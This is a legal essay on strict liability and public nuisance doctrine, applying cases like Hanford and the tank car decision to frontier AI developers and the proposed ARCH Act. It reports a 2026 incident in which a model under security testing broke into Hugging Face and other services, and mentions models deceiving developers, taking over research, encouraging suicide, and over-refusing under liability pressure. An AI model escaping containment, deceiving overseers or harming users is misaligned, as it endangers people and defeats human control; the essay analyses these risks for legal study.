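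The appeals court reversed, in an opinion that Open Casebook prints in full. Posner began with factor (c), whether reasonable care could have removed the danger. He contrasted the case with *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd rushing in to help trampled the vegetables. The balloonist could not have steered to a chosen spot however careful he was, but he could have flown over open country or stayed on the ground. Strict liability gave balloonists a reason to consider those alternatives.

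In the Chicago case, the chemical spilled because someone had failed to maintain a lid on the tank car. Acrylonitrile does not corrode a tank car's valves, and Posner thought the danger of a spill from a well-maintained car was negligible. Negligence law already gave companies a reason to maintain their cars. Routing the chemical around Chicago would have meant a longer journey, perhaps on worse track, and possibly more accidents. Posner saw no change in the activity that would have prevented the spill at a reasonable cost, so he concluded that strict liability would add nothing useful to negligence law.

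Posner also held that only activities, not substances, can be abnormally dangerous. The relevant activity was carrying acrylonitrile by rail through a city, and the railway was suing the company that had made and shipped the chemical. A manufacturer is not strictly liable under this doctrine merely because its product is dangerous in someone else's hands, even if it could foresee the danger. The railway's lawyer had conceded that her argument would also cover at least the 52 chemicals ranked as more hazardous on a list of those most often shipped by rail. Posner was unwilling to extend liability that far.

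The trial judge had found that some risk of disaster remains whenever a railway carries large quantities of anything. Posner dismissed this as a truism and asked how likely such a disaster was if everyone took care. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, traces the disagreement to the judges' different readings of the Restatement factors. Under Posner's reading, the plaintiff railway could still go back to the trial court and sue for negligence, but it would have to prove which company was at fault. Posner listed four that might have neglected the lid, including the railway itself.

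Many other courts have reasoned as Posner did. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions, most of them from the 1980s and 1990s, and found that plaintiffs rarely won. Judges usually decided, often without hearing evidence on the point, that reasonable care could make the activity safe enough. Boston calls this the "negligence barrier" and thinks it distorts the original rule. Plaintiffs now have to show, in effect, that nobody could have proved negligence, whereas Fletcher won without proving that the mill owners were negligent.

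How broadly a court describes the activity can also decide the case. No amount of care will prevent harm if the activity is storing petrol in a leaking underground tank, but care will prevent most leaks if the activity is storing petrol underground. Most courts prefer the broader description.

### Plutonium at Hanford

Plaintiffs got past this barrier in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008). DuPont, and later General Electric, ran a site in Washington State that made plutonium for the US government, including for the Nagasaki bomb. The process released radioactive iodine, which settled on nearby farmland and reached people mainly through cows' milk. More than 2,000 residents claimed it had caused cancers and other diseases. The companies could have reduced the releases by letting the uranium cool longer, but the government wanted plutonium quickly.

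The companies argued that nobody in the 1940s understood the danger of radioactive iodine. The court replied that the illness only had to fall within a general field of danger that the companies should have anticipated, even if they could not have foreseen the particular illness. The project's own scientists had set limits on exposure.

The court applied the six factors and found that the risk was high, the possible harm was great and some iodine would have escaped however careful the companies were. Making plutonium was "hardly an activity of common usage". The court accepted that the country had placed a high value on the bomb, and that no location was very suitable for such a plant. Neither point outweighed the other factors, so the companies were strictly liable.

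The first of the companies' two further defences was an exception for people who carry on a dangerous activity because the law requires it, such as a railway that may not refuse a lawful cargo. DuPont had reluctantly taken on the work for a fee of one dollar, but the court held that the exception did not apply because DuPont had acted out of patriotic duty rather than legal duty.

The companies' second defence was that the releases had stayed within official limits. The court agreed that nuclear operators are not strictly liable for releases that federal law permits. But the wartime limits were internal guidelines without the force of law, so they did not protect the companies. If the limits had been binding federal law, the companies would not have been strictly liable for releases within them, even to people those releases had made ill.

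### Dangerous but common activities

Courts hold blasters and plutonium makers strictly liable partly because their activities are uncommon. US courts exempt common activities from this strict liability, however dangerous they are. Various courts have treated operating a dam, setting off fireworks and transporting hazardous substances as common. An activity can count as common even when only one company does it, if its effects are widespread, as with a gas company's pipes. Shavell thinks the requirement that an activity be uncommon is a mistake. If strict liability would make a town's only blaster safer, it would also make each of a hundred blasters safer, and together the hundred would cause far more accidents.

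In the tank car case, Posner defended the requirement that an activity be uncommon, suggesting that an extremely common activity is unlikely to be both very dangerous and impossible to make safer. Fletcher's reasoning would also support it, since people who all drive expose one another to similar risks. Shavell answers that driving remains very dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists, who don't impose a similar risk on drivers. He also found that the first Restatement's advisers seem to have invented the requirement, and that no other country he examined has it.

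Under English law, which Canadian courts largely follow, an activity can attract strict liability even if it is common in its industry. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery's chemicals had polluted a water supply. The House of Lords said that storing large quantities of chemicals was an almost classic non-natural use of land, even though it was common in the tanning industry. The tannery avoided liability only because it could not have foreseen the pollution. English law also requires the danger to escape from the defendant's land. In *Read v J Lyons* (1947), a munitions inspector lost her claim because the shell that injured her exploded inside the factory.

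Germany's civil code bases liability on fault, apart from a minor provision about animals. The legislature decides which other activities carry strict liability, so courts have little power to extend it.

### What the plaintiff still has to prove

Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the defendant caused the harm. The contractors in *Spano* blamed the garage's cracks on age and poor maintenance, and New York's highest court sent the case back for a decision on what had caused the cracks.

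Causation was the main dispute at Hanford, where each plaintiff had to show that they would not have become ill without the radiation. Studies had linked thyroid disease to doses of at least 100 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and some suggested that 40 might be enough. None of the plaintiffs had received more than 100, and many had received less than 40. Six of them went to trial in 2005 as test cases, about 15 years after the first suit. Two, both with thyroid cancer, won $227,508 and $317,251. Three lost, and the jury could not agree about the sixth, who then lost a second trial. The Ninth Circuit later ordered new trials for the three who lost the first trial because of mistakes about the evidence, but it upheld the requirement to prove causation.

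The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the pedestrian has to prove negligence. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting in Washington State frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away into killing their young. The state's supreme court refused to hold the blaster strictly liable, because people regard blasting as dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for frightening animals.

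Under section 522 of the Restatement (Second), the operator of an abnormally dangerous activity remains liable even if an unexpected storm, an animal or another person's recklessness helped to cause the accident. On this point the plaintiff has an easier task than in negligence. For example, a company that stores explosives cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody could have predicted the reckless trespasser who set them off.

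Finally, someone must have suffered actual harm. Three Hanford residents who had no symptoms asked the companies to pay for regular medical checks. The court refused because the federal law on nuclear accidents compensates people for injury, sickness or death, and the residents had not yet suffered any of these. Some states allow claims for medical checks after other toxic exposures. But under this doctrine, someone who blasts beside a crowded street and causes no harm is not liable to the people there, however great the danger was.

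## Whether frontier AI development is an abnormally dangerous activity

Training a frontier AI model may resemble blasting in that few companies do it and it could hurt bystanders even if the company is careful. Gabriel Weil argues that the law should therefore make developers pay for the harm their models cause, whether or not they were at fault. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would rather rely on negligence and make it easier to prove.

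Weil and Ramakrishnan first disagreed in 2024 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that frontier AI development "could conceivably qualify" as abnormally dangerous, but that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. They thought the right mix of negligence and strict liability needed more study. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way of governing AI, and that strict liability would work better than negligence.

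Ramakrishnan's later article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), takes a firmer position. It opposes strict liability both as a general rule for AI and as a special rule for its most dangerous abilities. This view may influence judges. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has begun a project on physical harm from AI called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and Ramakrishnan is one of the two professors leading it.

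Both accept that negligence law already applies to AI developers, that ordinary damages cannot properly deter a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company, and that legislation would help. They disagree mainly about whether a developer should be liable for harm it caused despite taking reasonable care.

### Whether reasonable care is enough

The newer Restatement test requires that a highly significant risk remain even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to dynamite and to a neighbour's pet tiger, which can hurt people even if the owner takes precautions. In the Lawfare reply, Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for an AI system of unlimited ability. Weil thinks no rules short of a global ban on models above a certain capability level would ensure safety.

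Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applies the doctrine to a recent accident. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, concludes that advanced AI creates a danger to digital infrastructure that no company can fully remove.

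The accident is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because Porcaro also says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. Judge Posner refused to impose strict liability for the leaking tank car because proper maintenance would have prevented the spill. OpenAI's lawyers could similarly argue that better isolation would have contained the model. They might defeat a strict liability claim that way, but they would nearly concede a negligence claim.

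Developers face the same dilemma in other cases. If they say that careful work makes their models safe, a serious accident suggests that they were careless, but saying that no amount of care would have helped supplies part of the case for strict liability. So far they have argued that they were careful. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged encouragement, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

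Weil's argument is strongest for the systems that worry people most. A bank can ask for better fraud filters, but Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence. A judge would still have to find that the remaining risk is highly significant. A 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity would surely qualify, since people who use explosives are strictly liable for far smaller dangers, but the developer's experts would say the true figure is much lower.

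### Whether building the model can itself be negligent

*Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 draft by Weil that Ramakrishnan discusses, relies on courts' reluctance to ask whether a defendant should have carried on an activity at all. Weil argues that if a model does something current science could neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, and "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

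Ramakrishnan thinks this misstates the law, because releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

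Judges do sometimes refuse to let a jury consider such questions. Few would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer route to the shops because it was prettier, even though the extra miles endanger pedestrians. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms, which tolerate a lot of driving. No similar norm allows a company to release a dangerous AI system on the ground that nobody knows how to control it, and Ramakrishnan thinks a company that used this defense would risk punitive damages.

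This is a good answer when a model has injured someone in a way its developer had reason to expect. It is less convincing for the decision to train a more powerful model. A drug company has trial results that show how harmful its drug is, but one expert might put the chance of disaster from the next AI model at one in ten and another at one in a million. A judge might not want a jury to decide on that evidence whether a whole industry should stop. Strict liability avoids that question because the jury only has to decide whether the model caused the harm.

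Weil also worries about causation. Suppose a company skips a safety test and its model later gives someone dangerous advice that leads to an injury. To win a negligence case, the victim must show that the test would have led the company to fix the model or hold it back. This is hard to show because nobody can trace a model's workings in enough detail. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the advice caused the injury.

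Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The shipping company had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a rescue attempt would have succeeded.

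### Clear malfunctions

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove when a model has plainly malfunctioned. If the model did something that would be a crime or a tort if a person did it, such as stealing money or urging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer from this alone that the developer was negligent. A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

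This brings the two professors' positions close together. If a model shut down a power grid on its own, neither would make the victims identify a precaution the developer had failed to take. Weil would make the developer pay even if it had been careful, while Ramakrishnan would let it try to persuade the jury that it had been. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, which could remove that defence. In a 2025 case against Character Technologies, a federal trial court in Florida held that chatbots are products, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

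Other scholars have looked for a middle position. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some uses of AI and strict liability to others, depending on the setting and the type of harm. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises the idea of a single strict rule for all AI harms.

Weil's further reason for denying careful developers a defence is that negligence only pushes companies to adopt well-established precautions, whereas strict liability also rewards them for discovering new ones. This matters a great deal if the established precautions are inadequate. Weil says that van der Merwe and colleagues accept this argument, which somewhat overstates their view. They wrote that strict liability gives "especially clear incentives" to go beyond what regulations require, but that negligence can encourage this too.

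### Whether frontier AI is in common use

An activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous under the newer Restatement test, and is less likely to count as one under the older test. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly uncommon, at least with current technology, because they require so much computing power. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly mention the small number of developers as a reason strict liability might apply.

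More than a billion people use AI, however, so a developer could compare its models to a gas company's pipes, which can count as common even if only one company runs them. A plaintiff could answer that blasting is not common even though millions of people drive through the tunnels it creates. The gas pipe comparison fits a chatbot that people use at home, while training the model is more like blasting.

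Ramakrishnan expects the plaintiff's argument to weaken as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build dangerous models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that freely downloadable Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. A rule that imposed strict liability based on hacking ability might soon cover a common technology.

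This objection is less persuasive for frontier training. Even if 30 companies could afford to train the world's most capable models, such training would not be common in the way that driving is. The objection also illustrates Shavell's complaint about the test, since the spread of dangerous models would weaken the case for strict liability while increasing the danger.

### Training, testing, release and use

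A plaintiff has to say which activity is abnormally dangerous, and the choice affects the rest of the case. Using AI is a poor candidate because so many people do it for harmless purposes. Releasing it is a difficult one because courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. The Restatement likewise does not treat selling guns as dangerous in itself.

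Training and internal testing fit the doctrine better, because the developer is the one running the model. A model that breaks out of a test resembles the water that escaped from the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Many of the worst scenarios also begin before release. Developers use their most powerful models internally to speed up AI research, and Ramakrishnan thinks dismissing the risk that misaligned models will take over that work would be a grave mistake.

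The OpenAI break-ins would nevertheless make a weak first case. As Porcaro acknowledges, strict liability for dangerous activities has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data. By late July, the only reported loss was the answers to a test of hacking skill. A plaintiff would have a better chance if a similar accident had disabled a hospital and killed a patient.

Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that product liability would not cover most such accidents, because it applies only to things that a company sells or distributes. It would exclude a model that the developer used only internally, or one that a thief stole from its servers. Ramakrishnan treats this gap as a reason to rely on negligence, but strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities could fill it equally well, since it does not require a sale.

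The method of release also affects whether anyone can prove who caused the harm. A company can keep a model on its own servers and record what users do, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. After an attack with a downloaded copy, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though this is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this problem worse. Under negligence, a developer that publishes weights without a good reason might at least be found careless.

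Writing in Lawfare in 2024, Ramakrishnan and co-authors noted that negligence law can discourage companies from investigating dangers, since records of what they find could help a plaintiff prove that they knew. They suggested replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks as a possible remedy. Ramakrishnan now doubts that this would help much. Evidence that a company knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that its model can cause harm would be even more useful to plaintiffs who no longer had to prove fault.

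### Misuse by someone else

If terrorists used an AI model to design a deadly disease, the developer would argue that the terrorists, not the company, caused the deaths. The older Restatement's rule about other people's recklessness does not mention deliberate crimes.

Ramakrishnan offers several examples against strict liability for every kind of misuse. A model teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner learns to hack into a stranger's cryptocurrency account. Another makes sending email more efficient, which helps a criminal spread malicious software. A university carelessly adapts a third model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the original developers liable merely for making the models available.

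These examples are persuasive, but they do not refute a rule limited to extreme dangers. Designing new pathogens is plausibly an abnormally dangerous activity, even though teaching someone to program is not. Ramakrishnan considers such a rule and objects that nobody could say where it should stop. It might cover a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, but it is less clear how a court should treat a model that can find flaws in sophisticated software, or only in simple software. These models differ in how much danger they create, and Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence case would address the degree of danger more directly.

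Judges already make such distinctions when they treat blasting as abnormally dangerous and other demolition work as ordinary, so the difficulty does not seem insurmountable. Ramakrishnan's other objection, that the ability to find software flaws also helps people repair them, is harder to answer. If attackers already had comparable tools, publishing a strong model might prevent more attacks than it enabled, but strict liability would still make its developer pay for every attack it helped with.

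Neither professor thinks developers should escape all responsibility for misuse. Some people in the industry think they should, a view Ramakrishnan calls "indefensible". Negligence law already covers some extreme cases. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Developers that store dangerous models could have a similar duty.

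Weil accepts that liability for misuse has limits. If Meta published a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if Chinese companies learned from the published model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone, Weil thinks no court would hold Meta liable for that injury. Racing of this kind is one of the main ways a developer might raise extinction risk, and strict liability would not make the developer pay for it.

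### Social value

An activity's social value is a factor only in the older Restatement test, but Ramakrishnan thinks the value of AI is the best reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, whichever test a court uses. Developers receive only part of the benefit their models produce, so making them pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold useful services.

Suppose a medical chatbot brings patients $10 million in benefits and causes $2 million in harm, even though its developer takes every reasonable precaution. The developer earns $1 million from it after expenses. Society is better off with the chatbot, but under strict liability the developer must pay for the harm, so it loses $1 million and will withdraw the chatbot. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for the harm and keeps offering it.

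Weil would pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Letting companies avoid paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps dangerous projects as well as useful ones. Weil also expects developers to respond to strict liability mostly by making their products safer, where they can do so without giving up much of the benefit.

Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular answers. Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a common medicine. The information will probably help, but someone might use it for self-harm. A developer that has to pay for every such injury will make its model refuse too often, however large its annual subsidy. The government would have to reward individual kinds of answer to correct this, which would be very hard to administer.

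Ramakrishnan's argument is the more persuasive one for everyday services. It matters less for the gravest dangers, because patients do not need a chatbot that can design a pathogen, and a developer that blocks such requests gives up little of value. Courts can also impose strict liability on socially valuable activities, as they did for plutonium production at Hanford.

These points make it unlikely that a court would apply strict liability to AI in general. A claim about training or internal testing would be more plausible, especially if someone had died and the developer could not name a precaution that would have prevented the death. Even then, the plaintiff would be asking judges to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which they have been reluctant to do for decades.

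### The legislative route

A legislature can settle most of these disputes by passing a statute. Ramakrishnan accepts that it could declare certain AI abilities abnormally dangerous regardless of the courts' tests, though he thinks doing so would be unwise. Weil prefers legislation to waiting for judges because companies would know the rules before an accident.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. Its short case for the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. That is an argument for enforcing negligence law more firmly. The usual argument for strict liability is that reasonable care would not be enough, and the bill itself includes a finding to that effect.

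The Future of Life Institute's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act*, would declare "the development, training, and release" of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous. Courts would no longer have to decide whether care is enough to make the activity safe, whether the activity is common or whether AI is valuable. The Act would apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold each state could change, to train a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Businesses and individuals that only use such a model would not be liable under the Act, but other laws would still apply to them.

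The developer would be strictly liable for any of four kinds of catastrophic harm:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage in a year.

The deaths can add up over 12 months and across all of a developer's models, rather than occurring in one disaster. If a company's chatbots caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the families could sue under the Act without proving fault. Below 100, they would need another legal basis, such as negligence. The definition therefore covers much more than the bioweapons and infrastructure attacks that the institute uses to justify the bill. Ramakrishnan's worry about overcautious answers would also apply again, since a company with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 deaths this way.

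If several developers worked on the model that caused the harm, the Act would make them jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, a second gives it new abilities, and the resulting model does $2 billion of damage. If the second developer is bankrupt, the victims could recover everything from the first. A developer that pays could ask the others to contribute according to their share in causing the harm. Developers whose part was too remote would not be liable.

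A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version within five years. The Act has no exception for criminal misuse, so a developer could not avoid liability just by showing that terrorists had used its model, though it might still argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Developers also could not defend themselves by saying the AI had acted on its own. California already bars this defence in civil cases, though its law does not impose strict liability.

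The Act would also stop developers from shifting the cost of liability to their customers. If a developer sold a hospital access to its model on condition that the hospital reimburse it for any lawsuit, that condition would be void. So would terms that limit the developer's liability or force victims into private arbitration. But the wording seems too broad, because it would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability under the Act, including insurance policies. The drafters were probably thinking of customers, but without an exception for insurers, the Act could leave developers uninsured and victims with less money to collect.

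Other legislators have proposed narrower rules. A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the AI system. In Congress, the 2025 AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

Congress could also override state liability laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, supported the moratorium, partly because differing state liability rules could burden smaller developers. Weil (2025) argued against it in *The Case for AI Liability*.

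### Strict liability when the feared harm is extinction

The ARCH Act would make it easier to sue after a catastrophe that left survivors and a solvent developer. It would help much less if the developer could not pay for the damage, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability may then work worse than negligence. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three safety programmes, and without any of them the chance of disaster is 2%.

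| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage to everyone | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. It costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage. But the company cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the basic programme to the advanced one would cost it another $40 million and reduce its expected loss by only $25 million. If it cares only about money, it will choose the basic programme.

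Under negligence, a company can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would spend $50 million on it and expect to pay no damages. The basic programme would cost $60 million, including expected damages, so the company would choose the advanced one. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could use this comparison to argue for better safeguards.

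The advantage is smaller than Ramakrishnan suggests. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the company would spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. With these figures, the company would not take the precautions society needs under either rule.

After extinction, no court could apply either rule. Strict liability could still reduce extinction risk if the precautions developers took against smaller disasters also made extinction less likely. Better isolation of models during testing might reduce both risks, but a filter that stops a chatbot from helping fraudsters would do nothing about a model that deceives its own developers. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest precautions against small harms may not reduce the largest risks, and would add compulsory insurance and punitive damages for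 near misses. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that the government urgently needs to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs.

The ARCH Act lets a state attorney general ask a court for an injunction against a developer, which is the Act's one remedy that might work before a catastrophe. But the Act does not forbid training a frontier model or set a safety standard. It only makes developers pay for catastrophes that have already happened, so it is unclear what violation an attorney general could allege before one occurs.

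## Public nuisance and its limits

Public officials who think a company is endangering everyone can already sue it for public nuisance, without waiting for a legislature to pass something like the ARCH Act. A judge who agrees can order the company to stop or to pay for removing the danger. State courts disagree, however, about how far this old doctrine applies to modern industry.

The English Crown first used public nuisance doctrine in the Middle Ages to clear obstructions from public roads and waterways. Kendrick, in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), quotes a list of things English law has at some time treated as public nuisances, including laying manure in the street, selling unsound meat, keeping a tiger in a pen beside the highway and refusing to feed a traveller at an inn. American officials later used the doctrine against sewage in rivers, brothels and, in the 1890s,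 a railway strike. A century later, it provided the framework for the lawsuits that led tobacco companies to agree to pay the states $246 billion.

### What makes a nuisance public

Section 821B of the Restatement (Second) defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". The drafters' examples include a pond that breeds malarial mosquitoes, a blocked highway, a widespread bad smell and a store of explosives in the middle of a city. The Oklahoma Supreme Court quoted these examples in *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021).

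Section 3479 of California's Civil Code, reprinted in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009), defines a nuisance as anything that is "injurious to health", is indecent or offensive to the senses, or obstructs the free use of property, if it interferes with "the comfortable enjoyment of life or property". Unlawfully blocking a river, park, street or similar public place also counts. Under section 3480, in the current text on OpenJurist's *Cal. Civ. Code § 3480*, a nuisance is public if it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if it doesn't harm them all equally.

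A private nuisance is a wrong to someone's rights in land. Open Casebook's *Nuisance* gives the Restatement's definition, "a nontrespassory invasion of another's interest in the private use and enjoyment of land". If a workshop's smoke drifts into one neighbour's garden, the neighbour can sue for private nuisance. If the smoke covers the town, it is a public nuisance as well, and the town's officials can sue even if none of them owns affected land.

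### What an official has to prove

*Litigating Public Nuisance Claims* (Mullenix, 2023) divides the claim into four elements. The defendant must have done something that caused an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, and it must be possible to abate the interference.

A right common to the public is more than a large number of private rights. On the narrower view, which Oklahoma's court takes, a million people who each burn a hand on a faulty toaster have suffered a million private injuries. A factory that poisons the river supplying a million people with water, however, interferes with something they share. Oklahoma's court gives air, water and public rights of way as examples of shared resources. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to many separate users is closer to the toaster case. Extinction risk is more like the poisoned river, since a single event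 would kill everyone, including people who had never bought anything from an AI company.

California courts call an interference substantial if it causes significant harm, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. An AI developer could therefore cite the benefits of its models in its defense, as it could under the older Restatement test for abnormally dangerous activities.

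States differ most over the defendant's connection to the nuisance. California requires only that the defendant created or helped create the nuisance, even if someone else now controls it. Oklahoma's court also considers whether the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm when the harm occurred. A developer has that control over a model it runs on its own servers, but loses it over copies made by others after it publishes the weights, because it cannot switch those copies off.

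The plaintiff must also prove causation. In California, the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in creating the nuisance, but even a very minor contribution is enough if it is more than negligible or theoretical.

### The special-injury rule

Officials bring most public nuisance cases. California's Code of Civil Procedure, reprinted in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), lets district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys sue in the name of the people of the state. A private person can sue only after suffering a special injury. *Public Nuisance as Modern Business Tort* (2021) reports that US courts take this to mean an injury distinct from the general public's. The injury must differ in kind, not just in severity.

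If someone digs a trench across a public road, drivers who have to take a longer route can't sue over the detour. But a cyclist who rides into the trench in the dark and breaks a leg can sue, because that is a different kind of injury. This rule spares the person who dug the trench from thousands of lawsuits over the same inconvenience and leaves the public's representatives to pursue the shared complaint.

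The special injury rule works badly for people who all face the same serious danger. In *Venuto v. Owens-Corning* (1971), four Californians complained that emissions from a fibreglass plant hid the hills around the Santa Clara Valley and harmed the health of people in the county. They lost because they had suffered the same kind of harm as everyone else. Someone who sued an AI developer over extinction risk would have the same problem, because everybody would die and no plaintiff could point to a different kind of injury. Hugging Face could show that it suffered a special injury when an OpenAI model broke into its systems, but it faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

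The rule may rest on a mistake about an English case of 1535, to which courts trace private claims for public nuisance. *Modernizing Public Nuisance* (2001) argues that the passage lawyers rely on was only a hypothetical example from a dissenting judge, and that later lawyers misread even the example. On this reading, the example supported claims by anyone who suffers a greater degree of harm than the rest of the public. Canadian law is less settled than American law on this point. According to UBC Wiki, the Newfoundland and Labrador Court of Appeal has accepted that a difference in degree should be enough.

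Even the more generous test would do little to help a plaintiff worried about extinction. A ten-year-old would lose more years of life than a ninety-year-old, but would share that greater loss with everyone else of the same age. The special-injury rule does not apply to private nuisance, so a landowner can sue over a harm that the whole town shares. But the landowner must still show an injury to the use and enjoyment of their own land, and the risk of extinction does not stop anyone from using their land today. In practice, a nuisance claim about extinction risk depends on whether an attorney general or a city's lawyers are willing to bring it.

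### Lead paint in California

The best precedent for such officials is a case ten California cities and counties won against three companies that had sold lead paint. Lead causes irreversible brain damage in children. The federal government banned lead paint in homes in 1978, but old paint turns to dust, especially where windows and doors rub, and young children swallow it. After a trial in 2013, a judge ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra, whose predecessor Fuller had made paint, to put $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the danger.

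The California Court of Appeal upheld most of that decision in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017). Making and selling lead paint, or failing to warn customers, would not have been enough to make the companies liable. They were liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies must have known of the danger, not just that they should have known.

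There was plenty of evidence that the paint companies knew lead paint was dangerous. In 1900 a Sherwin-Williams magazine described white lead, the pigment in the paint, as "a deadly cumulative poison". In 1910 a lawyer for the paint manufacturers went to Congress to oppose a bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the label. In the 1930s the companies' trade association told its members that children were often poisoned by paint on toys, cradles and woodwork. The companies replied that nobody at the time understood how very small doses of lead harm children, or how household dust carries it into their bodies. The court held that the companies had to know the paint seriously endangered children, but not the exact route or dose.

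This part of the decision would help a plaintiff suing an AI developer. Developers disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen, but in California a company that knew its product was seriously dangerous could not escape liability just because it had misunderstood how the product caused harm. The plaintiff would still have to show that the developer knew a particular system was dangerous. A general warning to investors about advanced AI is weaker evidence of this than a paint company's description of its own main ingredient as a poison.

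The companies also argued that any harm occurred in private homes, where the public has no right to be. The court answered that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and that the public has a right to housing that does not poison children. This broad view of public rights extends a doctrine that began with blocked roads to dangers inside thousands of separate homes.

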